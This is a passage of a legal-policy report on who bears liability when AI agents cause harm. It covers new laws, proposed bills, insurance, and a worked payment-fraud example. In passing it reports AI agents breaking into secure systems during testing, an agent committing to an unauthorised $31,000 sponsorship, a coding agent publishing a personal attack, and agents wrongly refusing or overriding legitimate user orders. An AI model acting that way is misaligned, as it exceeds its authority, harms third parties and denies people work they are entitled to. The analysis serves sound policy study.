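California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by arguing that the system acted autonomously (Yao, 2026, *Acting with AI*). Other defences remain available, including that the AI did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly to blame. So a deployer can't answer a lawsuit with "the AI agent decided to pay", but it can still argue that the purchasing manager tricked the agent. Perplexity's defence would also remain available, because Perplexity blamed the user and not the AI.

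The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for a defect even if it took care, and a company that substantially modifies a product can count as its manufacturer. Companies responsible for the same harm are jointly and severally liable. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect in some cases that are too technically complex for the claimant to prove.

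The manufacturer keeps some defences, such as arguing that the state of scientific knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, although member states may remove that defence. More importantly, the directive lets individuals claim for injury, damaged property and destroyed data, but not for purely financial loss. It would cover a patient injured by a defective prescribing agent, but not a business that lost $9,000 to a swindler.

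A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people sue a company that had been careless with AI, partly by letting courts presume that the carelessness caused the harm. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Someone harmed by a careless deployer must therefore rely on national rules on fault.

### What Congress is considering

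In the United States, pressure for new liability laws has come largely from incidents in which AI agents did things nobody asked for. *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, from the Institute for Law & AI, describes how 700 OpenAI agents broke into secure systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Google have also disclosed break-ins by their models during testing. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House wants lawsuits, not new rules, to keep AI safe, but that experts doubt whether existing law covers rogue agents. One difficulty is that hacking laws generally require intent, and a company whose agents escape from a test may not have intended a break-in.

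Members of Congress have proposed several answers, none of which is law.

| Proposal | Stage | Who would be liable |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | House discussion draft | Developers, for their models' unintended acts against third parties |
| CLAIM Act | House draft | Developers, whom third parties could sue more easily when AI agents cause harm |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Introduced in the Senate | Developers and operators, in civil and criminal cases, for hacking by AI agents |
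| AI LEAD Act | Senate bill | Developers, for defective designs, missing warnings and broken warranties |

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts the SAFE AI Act among the strongest AI bills so far and notes that it would leave stronger state laws in place. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs announced the Act's outline in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), which emphasises civil penalties. Penalties normally go to the government, so the separate liability for unintended acts matters more to someone seeking compensation.

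The word "unintended" seems to limit the draft considerably. The developer would pay if an AI agent broke into a company's computers during a test, because nobody intended the harm. But if a purchasing manager used an AI agent to steal, the manager would have intended the harm, so the developer might owe nothing under this clause, even if its model went ahead despite every warning sign.

The two other proposals aimed at AI agents may have similar gaps. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act concerns harm that developers' agents cause to third parties (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy covers hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*), so it would not cover a false invoice that an AI agent pays through the normal system.

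The White House's March 2026 framework recommends that states not hold developers liable for third parties' unlawful use of their models, according to *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* (Tran, 2026). Pharmacists get no such blanket protection when a doctor breaks the law. A fair argument for this difference is that a developer is further from a user's instruction than a pharmacist is from a prescription, and usually can't see the instruction. That argument is weaker when the developer runs the AI agent itself and has the whole conversation on its own computers.

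The AI LEAD Act relies more on ordinary product law. Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* lists the claims the Act would allow against developers. The Act's definition of a deployer, in the text published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, includes anyone who operates an AI system for personal use. Someone who asks an AI agent to book a holiday could therefore count as a deployer, although this report would call that person a user.

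### Deployer, user and developer

Yao cites a *New York Times* report about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

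A deployer that offered this agent to customers could be liable for its own carelessness, for example if it set no spending limit or didn't require approval for contracts. Moffatt suggests it is also responsible for what the agent tells customers on its behalf. It could defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care, or that the customer had switched off a safeguard after a clear warning. A deployer's liability may be greater if its AI agent hires other AI agents to do parts of a task. Gabison and Xian think a court would probably treat a bad choice by the first agent as its principal's failure to supervise it.

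Users are most exposed to liability when they wanted the harmful act or knowingly approved it. Heyneman could argue that he did neither. Yao agrees that a general request to arrange meetings should not authorise a five-figure payment, and compares such a user to a client who hires an independent contractor and lets them choose their methods. The client generally isn't liable if those methods are careless. The comparison would help less if the user had given the agent blanket authority to sign contracts, and a court might then reduce the user's damages.

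A developer can be liable for a defective model or for failing to warn about its limits. It can argue in defence that the deployer changed the model in a way it couldn't foresee, or that a competent professional ignored the developer's warnings. The second defence resembles the learned intermediary doctrine that protects drug makers. Yao would allow it only if the AI system had shown its sources and uncertainty. In one case, lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Yao would put most of the blame on the lawyers if the system had displayed a warning to check the citations, but would assign some of it to the developer if the system had presented invented cases as real.

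Contracts can shift these losses between the developer and the deployer. Suppose an AI agent injures an outsider, who wins $50,000 from the deployer under joint and several liability. A jury puts 60% of the blame on the developer, so the deployer could normally recover $30,000 from it. If their contract limits the developer's liability to the past year's fees of $6,000, the deployer recovers only that and bears the other $44,000. The limit doesn't bind the outsider, who didn't sign the contract and can still collect the full $50,000 from the deployer, or sue the developer if the deployer is bankrupt.

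A user who accepts the deployer's terms may lose some rights. Doctronic's terms, for example, originally limited claims to $200. Legislators can restrict such terms, as Utah did. The EU directive likewise forbids manufacturers from using contracts to exclude their liability to injured people.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI laws, says that developers routinely use contracts to pass liability to businesses that can do little to test or safeguard the models. Its model state law on product liability would void such clauses. That would protect a small firm that can't negotiate with a large developer. It would also prevent a well-informed deployer from accepting more risk for a lower price, which can make sense when the deployer wants to use the model for something unusually dangerous.

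### Insurance and assets held for an AI agent

An AI agent can't pay any of the $50,000 itself, because nobody can sue it and it owns nothing that a court could seize. A legislature could change this by requiring each deployer to insure its AI agent or set aside money for people the agent harms. Shipping law provides an old precedent by letting a creditor sue a ship and have a court sell it to pay the debt. The creditor then gets some money even if the owner is abroad or bankrupt.

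Money held in this way would help when a deployer runs a risky AI agent through a subsidiary with few assets. But the fund should add to the companies' liability rather than replace it, because a deployer that could lose only the fund would have less reason to take care. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 million loss, and a $5,000 safeguard would remove the risk. A deployer liable for the whole loss faces an average loss of $10,000 a year and should buy the safeguard. If the law let victims claim only from a $100,000 fund held for the agent, the deployer's average loss would be $1,000 a year, and it would save money by skipping the safeguard.

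Insurance also gives deployers little reason to make their AI agents safer if they all pay the same premium. An insurer can give them a reason by testing each agent and charging less for safer ones. In 2025 a start-up called Armilla began offering such cover through insurers at Lloyd's of London, for claims that arise when an AI tool performs worse than expected. But a tool can perform as well as expected and still make an expensive mistake, which such a policy may not cover.

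Other insurers have been reducing their cover for AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A deployer with ordinary business insurance may therefore have no cover for its AI agent and should check its policy.

The caution is understandable because many businesses use the same model. If 1,000 deployers each have a 1% chance of a $100,000 claim each year, and their failures are unrelated, an insurer can expect about ten claims a year, or $1 million. If one faulty update could make all the agents fail together, the yearly average might still be $1 million, but the insurer would need $100 million in the year it happened. Pharmacists' mistakes are much less likely to happen at the same time.

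### One party or several

*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a post on an online forum, argues that regulation works best when the party most able to prevent harm pays for all of it, regardless of fault, because that party then spends money on preventing harm rather than on paperwork to show it was blameless. The post would make whoever runs the model liable. Anthropic would be liable for Claude when Anthropic runs it, even on Google's hardware, and an individual who runs a downloaded model would be liable for that one. For many commercial AI agents, the developer would therefore pay, rather than the business that this report calls the deployer.

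Gabison and Xian describe a related economic argument that the loss should fall on whoever can avoid it at the lowest cost. Users often can't detect a defect in an AI agent or repair it if they do, which favors placing the loss on the companies that supply the agent. A reader of the forum post added that a negligence rule can discourage a company from looking for dangers, which is another good reason to impose liability regardless of fault.

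The post also proposes criminal liability, but the objections to this are strong. One reader pointed out that if his dog bites someone, he should pay the medical bills but not be treated as if he had bitten the victim himself. Another noted that individuals could avoid the risk by setting up a company just to run the AI. Compulsory insurance would handle that problem better than prosecution, because the victim would be paid no matter who owned the company.

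The main weakness of making one party pay for all the harm is that different parties can prevent different harms. The developer can train a model to detect warning signs, but only the deployer can connect it to the staff records and name a finance director to answer its questions. Suppose an AI agent causes average losses of $1,000 a year. Better testing by the developer would cost $100 and prevent $400 of that, and a review system run by the deployer would cost $100 and prevent another $500. If the developer pays for all the harm, the deployer saves $100 by having no review system. The developer could require one by contract, but it would have to check that thousands of customers complied.

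Splitting the losses equally would give both a reason to act here, because the testing would save the developer $200 and the review system would save the deployer $250. But if the testing cost $300, the developer would skip it to save $100, even though it would still be worth doing overall. A negligence rule avoids this by making a party that skips a worthwhile precaution pay for the resulting harm. Ramakrishnan, one of O'Keefe's co-authors on the law-following proposal, defends negligence, with qualifications, as a rule for companies that develop large AI models. Under a negligence rule, however, victims have to prove carelessness, and they bear the remaining $100 of losses when everyone has been careful.

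Yao's case for sharing liability depends on the agent's log. A court would ask what the user wanted, whether the harmful step was a means to that end, whether the agent had permission to take it, and whether the agent should have asked first. In Davos, the sponsorship was a means to what Heyneman wanted, but nobody gave him a chance to approve it. If an agent pursues a goal the user never had, Yao would clear the user and hold the developer strictly liable. A company that failed to keep a proper log would risk the court assuming that such a log would have counted against it.

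These practical questions would not always give a clear answer. In another of Yao's examples, an operator let a coding agent find bugs and write blog posts with little supervision, and it published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its work. The operator gave the agent too much freedom, and the developer may have built a system that could publish without review. A log could show both failures without showing how to divide the damages between the operator and the developer.

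An injured person shouldn't have to wait while companies argue over who is responsible. The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would let the person collect full damages from any liable company, then divide the cost among the companies by their actual contribution to the harm. This seems the best arrangement when several companies handle an order. For catastrophic harm, the institute proposes a separate law that would make developers strictly liable and exempt deployers and users altogether. That rule is easier to defend when an AI system escapes during testing, with no deployer or user to share the blame, than when a deployer causes a disaster by removing the safeguards.

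Some policy analysts would combine liability with other tools. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) considers lawsuits, immunity for companies that accept outside audits, and no-fault compensation. A compensation fund could cover losses that occur even when everyone has taken care. Immunity is riskier, because auditors check a system before it receives most of its orders. CVS pharmacists filled a corrupt doctor's prescriptions even though the company had written policies and training.

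## Overriding a refusal and taking on the liability

Courts usually divide a loss after it has happened, but the people involved could also decide part of the division beforehand. If an AI agent refuses an order, someone who still wants it carried out could override the refusal and accept liability for the result. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) propose a similar arrangement for robots and software agents in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, a short position paper. They have not yet built or tested such a system.

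Under this proposal, a machine checks whether an order is possible, safe, legally and ethically acceptable, and efficient. If it refuses, it must justify the refusal by showing why it could not have decided otherwise. It must provide a safety analysis if it refuses on safety grounds, or state the rule and the reason the rule exists if it refuses on legal or ethical grounds.

The person can answer a refusal by proving they have the authority to override it and accepting the liability. If the refusal is legal or ethical, they must also argue the point with the machine, though Slavkovik and colleagues don't say what would end the argument. Checking every order this closely would be slow, so one of their designs checks an order only when something about it raises a concern. For an AI agent that pays bills, a change in a supplier's bank details would be an obvious trigger.

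Some refusals are final under the proposal and others are not.

| Reason for refusing | Example | Can the user override it? |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | Making a sandwich when the house has no food | No |
| Dangerous to the user | Leading a blind owner across the road while a car runs a red light | Yes |
| Dangerous to others | Moving an industrial robot in a way that endangers nearby workers | No |
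| Damaging to the machine | Driving a robot taxi off-road | In an emergency |
| Unethical or antisocial | Sending phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or money | Yes |
| Illegal | Making an illegal U-turn | Yes |
| Inefficient | Cleaning a spill that another robot will clean later | In an emergency |

They allow so many overrides because they regard even autonomous machines as primarily tools that extend a person's will. In discussing the guide robot, they say the owner should not be able to force it forward, but their table allows this. The two positions can be reconciled if the override depends on what the owner knows. A blind owner who doesn't know about the car cannot accept the risk of being hit, but one whom the robot has warned can, although hardly anyone would.

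Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, also uses guide dogs as a model, but is mostly interested in when a machine should override a person. Suppose a blind person tells a guide robot to take the next turn. Under a five-step model that Mirsky developed with Peter Stone, the robot would:

1. keep in mind its standing goal, which is the person's safety;
2. work out what the person wants now, which is to reach a destination;
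3. infer the route the person plans to take;
4. check that route against both goals, and notice that the turn is safe but leads to a crossing the person can't manage;
5. propose another route, ask a question or, if necessary, refuse.

The third step is valuable for AI agents too, because it could reveal that a run of $9,800 invoices is part of a plan to stay below a $10,000 limit.

But Mirsky assumes for now that the person and the machine have the same goals. That is reasonable for a guide robot, but not for an AI agent whose manager may be stealing. Mirsky also leaves open who is responsible when a machine wrongly disobeys. In one of the paper's examples, a grammar checker corrects a critical error in a legal document after the user has rejected the correction. If the checker had misread a deliberately unusual clause, the user would send out the wrong contract without knowing it. Slavkovik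 and colleagues' approach is safer here, because the machine would give its reason and then let the user decide.

### Who can consent to the risk

A doctor can't free a pharmacist from the corresponding responsibility by accepting the blame. In the Hayes case, the doctor testified that he had no legitimate patients at the time and that none of his prescriptions had a proper medical purpose, but the Fifth Circuit still upheld the conviction of Hayes, the pharmacist. One of Hayes's customers had been selling the tablets on the street for $4 each, which put much of the danger on people who had no part in the arrangement between doctor and pharmacist.

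Slavkovik and colleagues recognise this problem when the danger is physical. They don't let an operator override a refusal that protects nearby workers, because the workers, unlike the operator, can't consent to the risk. Yet people who receive phishing emails can't consent either, and according to the table, a user could insist on sending them. The user could promise to repay the victims, but the promise is worth only what the user can pay, and someone who sends phishing emails is unlikely to keep it.

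Their surgeon example has the same flaw. They ask whether a medical robot should refuse a risky operation that the surgeon thinks necessary, and treat this as a case of protecting users from themselves. But the surgeon is the user and the patient bears the risk, so it is the patient's consent that matters. Similarly, when a pharmacist receives a dangerous prescription, the doctor gives the instruction and the patient bears the risk.

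It would be better to base the right to override a refusal on who would bear the harm than on the reason for the refusal. An illegal U-turn on an empty street may endanger only the passenger who demands it, while the same turn in heavy traffic also endangers other drivers. A single rule for all illegal orders would therefore be too strict in the first case or too lenient in the second.

English banking law makes a similar distinction. In 2018 criminals deceived Fiona Philipp and her husband into sending £700,000 from her account to the United Arab Emirates. Barclays rang her before each of the two payments, and she confirmed both. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that the bank had to carry out her instructions. Unless the contract said otherwise, refusing a clear order from her would have been a breach. Parliament can still choose to protect victims like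 her, and in 2023 it provided for a scheme that makes banks reimburse them, though not for international payments.

The rule is different when someone gives the order on the owner's behalf. The investment bank Daiwa held $204 million for a company called Singularis. Maan Al Sanea was the company's chairman and only shareholder, and he alone could sign for its accounts. He ordered Daiwa to pay the money to third parties, which left the company unable to pay its creditors. The UK Supreme Court held Daiwa liable in *Singularis Holdings Ltd v Daiwa Capital Markets Europe Ltd* (2019). As the court explained in *Philipp*, authority to give payment orders doesn't include authority to defraud the company. The trial judge had cut the damages by 25% because Al Sanea and the company's inactive directors were also at fault, according to a UK Supreme Court case summary (2019).

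Al Sanea had much the same power as the chief executive of the fictional cryptocurrency firm. If he had signed a form accepting liability for the payments, the creditors would have gained only a claim against the man who had emptied the account. But the bank has a duty to make enquiries only if it has reason for suspicion, as *Tacking fraud a duty of inquiry or a duty if on inquiry* (2026) explains.

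Since October 2025, European Union rules have required banks in euro countries to check whether the payee's name matches the account number and to warn the customer if it doesn't. The customer can pay despite the warning, but if the money then goes to the wrong person, the bank is not liable, provided it made the check properly. If the customer's bank fails to check, it must refund the customer at once, and it can recover the money from the payee's bank if that bank caused the failure.

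This arrangement is fair because the person who overrides the warning is normally risking their own money and has just been told exactly what is wrong. There is some evidence that such warnings change decisions. Australia introduced a similar check in July 2025, and one institution there reported that customers abandoned more than 570,000 payments after a "no match" result (Australian Payments Plus' *Businesses come on board as Confirmation of Payee enters its second year* (2026)). Only about 10,000 of those payments were going to accounts already on a financial-crime list. Many of the others may have been typing errors or genuine payments, so the figure doesn't show how much fraud the warnings prevented.

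### A $200,000 payment to a new account

An accounting firm uses an AI agent to pay the bills for a block of flats. The owners have hired a self-employed manager and authorised the manager to approve payments. The manager tells the agent to pay $200,000 to a roofing contractor. The contractor's bank details were changed yesterday, after an email announcing a new account. The accounting firm is the deployer, the manager is the user, and the company that trained the model is the developer.

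Thieves often send such emails. The FBI's internet crime centre, IC3, puts losses from business email fraud at $3 billion in 2025. The victim may not be able to recover the money from the bank that received it. A company called Studco sent a thief more than $550,000 after a false email about a supplier's new bank (Fourth Circuit, 2025). A trial judge held the receiving credit union liable for carelessness, but the appeals court reversed the decision because there was no evidence that the credit union actually knew the account name and number didn't match (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Fourth Circuit Holds UCC Article 4A Requires Beneficiary Banks Actual Knowledge* (2025)).

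The table shows how the deployer, user and developer might share the loss in each version of the story. Each set of figures lists them in that order, with money in thousands of dollars. The contractor's email is false in every row except the last, where it is genuine and a wrongful refusal costs the owners $20,000. The percentages are illustrative, and a real court could choose very different ones.

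| What the AI agent does | Share of blame (%) | Each owes only its own share | Joint and several, user can't pay | Deployer alone liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays | 60 / 20 / 20 | 120 / 40 / 40 | 150 / 0 / 50 | 200 / 0 / 0 |
| Asks the same manager, then pays | 40 / 50 / 10 | 80 / 100 / 20 | 160 / 0 / 40 | 200 / 0 / 0 |
| Asks someone independent, who stops the payment | No loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
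| Asks someone independent, who wrongly approves it | 80 / 20 / 0 | 160 / 40 / 0 | 200 / 0 / 0 | 200 / 0 / 0 |
| Refuses, and the manager overrides it | 20 / 80 / 0 | 40 / 160 / 0 | 200 / 0 / 0 | 200 / 0 / 0 |
| Refuses a genuine payment | 80 / 0 / 20 | 16 / 0 / 4 | 16 / 0 / 4 | 20 / 0 / 0 |

The figures assume that the owners were not careless and that the court doesn't count the manager's mistakes against them, although the English court did count something like that against Singularis. If the manager can't pay, the other two cover the manager's share in proportion to their own blame.

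They also assume that the owners can sue for a purely financial loss, which is far from certain. In December 2025 a federal appeals court ruled for an accounting firm that had unknowingly sent more than $100,000 of a client's money to a fraudster. Bloomberg Tax's *Accounting Firm Escapes Negligence Lawsuit Over Fraudster Theft* (2025) reports that the firm owed the client no general duty of care, and that the client's complaint was really about how the firm had performed its contract. The flat owners might therefore have to rely on their contract with the accounting firm, and they may have no contract with the developer.

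**The AI agent pays.** The accounting firm bears most of the blame because it didn't set the agent to stop when bank details changed. The manager should have rung the contractor, and the developer's model should have detected the warning sign. Courts have treated such a change as a serious warning. The Sixth Circuit's *Beau Townsend Ford Lincoln v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018) describes a truck dealer who wired $570,000 to a thief after receiving new bank details that conflicted with the earlier ones. The dealer bore the whole loss because its manager should have checked with the seller first.

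That case put the whole loss on the party best placed to prevent the fraud. In Beau Townsend itself, one car dealer sent $736,225 to a hacker who was using another dealer's email account. The Sixth Circuit ordered a trial to decide how responsible each dealer was, an approach closer to the division in the table. Ohio's state courts have not settled which rule applies, according to the law firm Reminger.

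The accounting firm needs a record of when the bank details changed, who changed them and what the AI agent could see when it paid. It also matters whose email the thief broke into. The Sixth Circuit's *Schultz Excavating & Asphalt v. Smyrna Ready Mix Concrete, LLC* quotes a trial judge who found that Schultz, which was awaiting payment, had a vulnerable email server. The judge put none of the loss on Schultz because the evidence didn't show that anyone had hacked the server.

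Suppose the firm asks the same manager, who believes the false email and confirms the payment. Asking does nothing to protect the owners, but it cuts the accounting firm's own share of the liability from $120,000 to $80,000. If each party owed only its own share, the firm could save money by asking a question that was unlikely to reveal anything. Under joint and several liability, if the manager can't pay, the firm loses that saving and owes slightly more than if it had never asked.

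The record should include the exact question the AI agent asked. The manager learns nothing new from "Please confirm this payment." If the agent had instead written that the account changed yesterday and that nobody had spoken to the contractor, it would be fairer to blame the manager for saying yes.

**It asks someone independent.** An employee of the accounting firm calls the contractor on the number in the original contract and learns that the email was false. In Beau Townsend, another dealership received false instructions for a purchase of about $220,000, became suspicious and contacted the seller, whose sales manager said he had never sent them. An email to the sales manager might not have worked, because the hacker was intercepting messages to him and the first buyer had received false emails saying that its money had arrived.

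If the call costs $50 and always reveals a fraud, then by the escalation arithmetic it is worth making once the chance of fraud exceeds 1 in 4,000. But the employee might carelessly call the number in the thief's email and approve the payment. The accounting firm would then bear most of the blame, because it is responsible for its employee's mistake. The record should name the employee and state the number called, where it came from and what the contractor said.

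The AI agent refuses, explaining that the account is new and that nobody has confirmed it by phone. The manager overrides the refusal and accepts liability in writing. Slavkovik and colleagues have this kind of exchange in mind. It would work well if the manager owned the flats and was risking their own money, as Philipp did, but here the money belongs to the owners. If each party owes only its own share and the manager is bankrupt, the owners recover $40,000 of their $200,000.

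The override may also protect the accounting firm less than the table suggests. A court might put much more than 20% of the blame on the firm because the firm's own log would prove that its AI agent had spotted the danger before paying. Daiwa had to pay 75% of Singularis's loss merely for failing to act on the warning signs.

Slavkovik and colleagues' table doesn't really cover this refusal, because it assumes that the machine knows what is wrong with an order. This AI agent only has a suspicion, like a pharmacist who sees a red flag. A phone call could settle the matter, so nobody should be able to override the refusal until someone has made the call. The override should come through a separate login, because a thief who has taken over the manager's email could also send it. For large sums, the firm should require a second person's approval and cap any override at an amount that the person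 making it, or their insurer, could repay. The record has to show the reason the manager saw for the refusal, proof of the manager's identity and authority, and exactly what the manager agreed to.

**The AI agent refuses a genuine payment.** The contractor has changed banks, as the payment order says. Nobody reviews the refusal, so the contractor stops work and rain causes $20,000 of damage. The manager gave a proper order and owes nothing. The accounting firm is mostly to blame because it gave the manager nobody to appeal to, and the developer bears the rest because its model refused too readily. An Indiana statute protects pharmacists who refuse in good faith, but no such statute protects the firm. If the firm's contract resembled the one in Philipp, refusing a valid order could itself be a breach. To prove that the refusal was wrong, the owners would need a record of when and why the AI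 agent refused and whom it told, along with later confirmation that the new account was genuine.

Making the deployer solely liable is the simplest rule for the owners, who would recover everything from the accounting firm in each case if it could pay. The rule would also give the firm a strong reason to make the phone call. But it would have to cover the $20,000 loss as well as the $200,000 one, or the firm could protect itself by refusing every payment to a new account. The manager would risk little by overriding a refusal unless a contract let the firm recover the money, and even then the firm would recover very little from a bankrupt manager.
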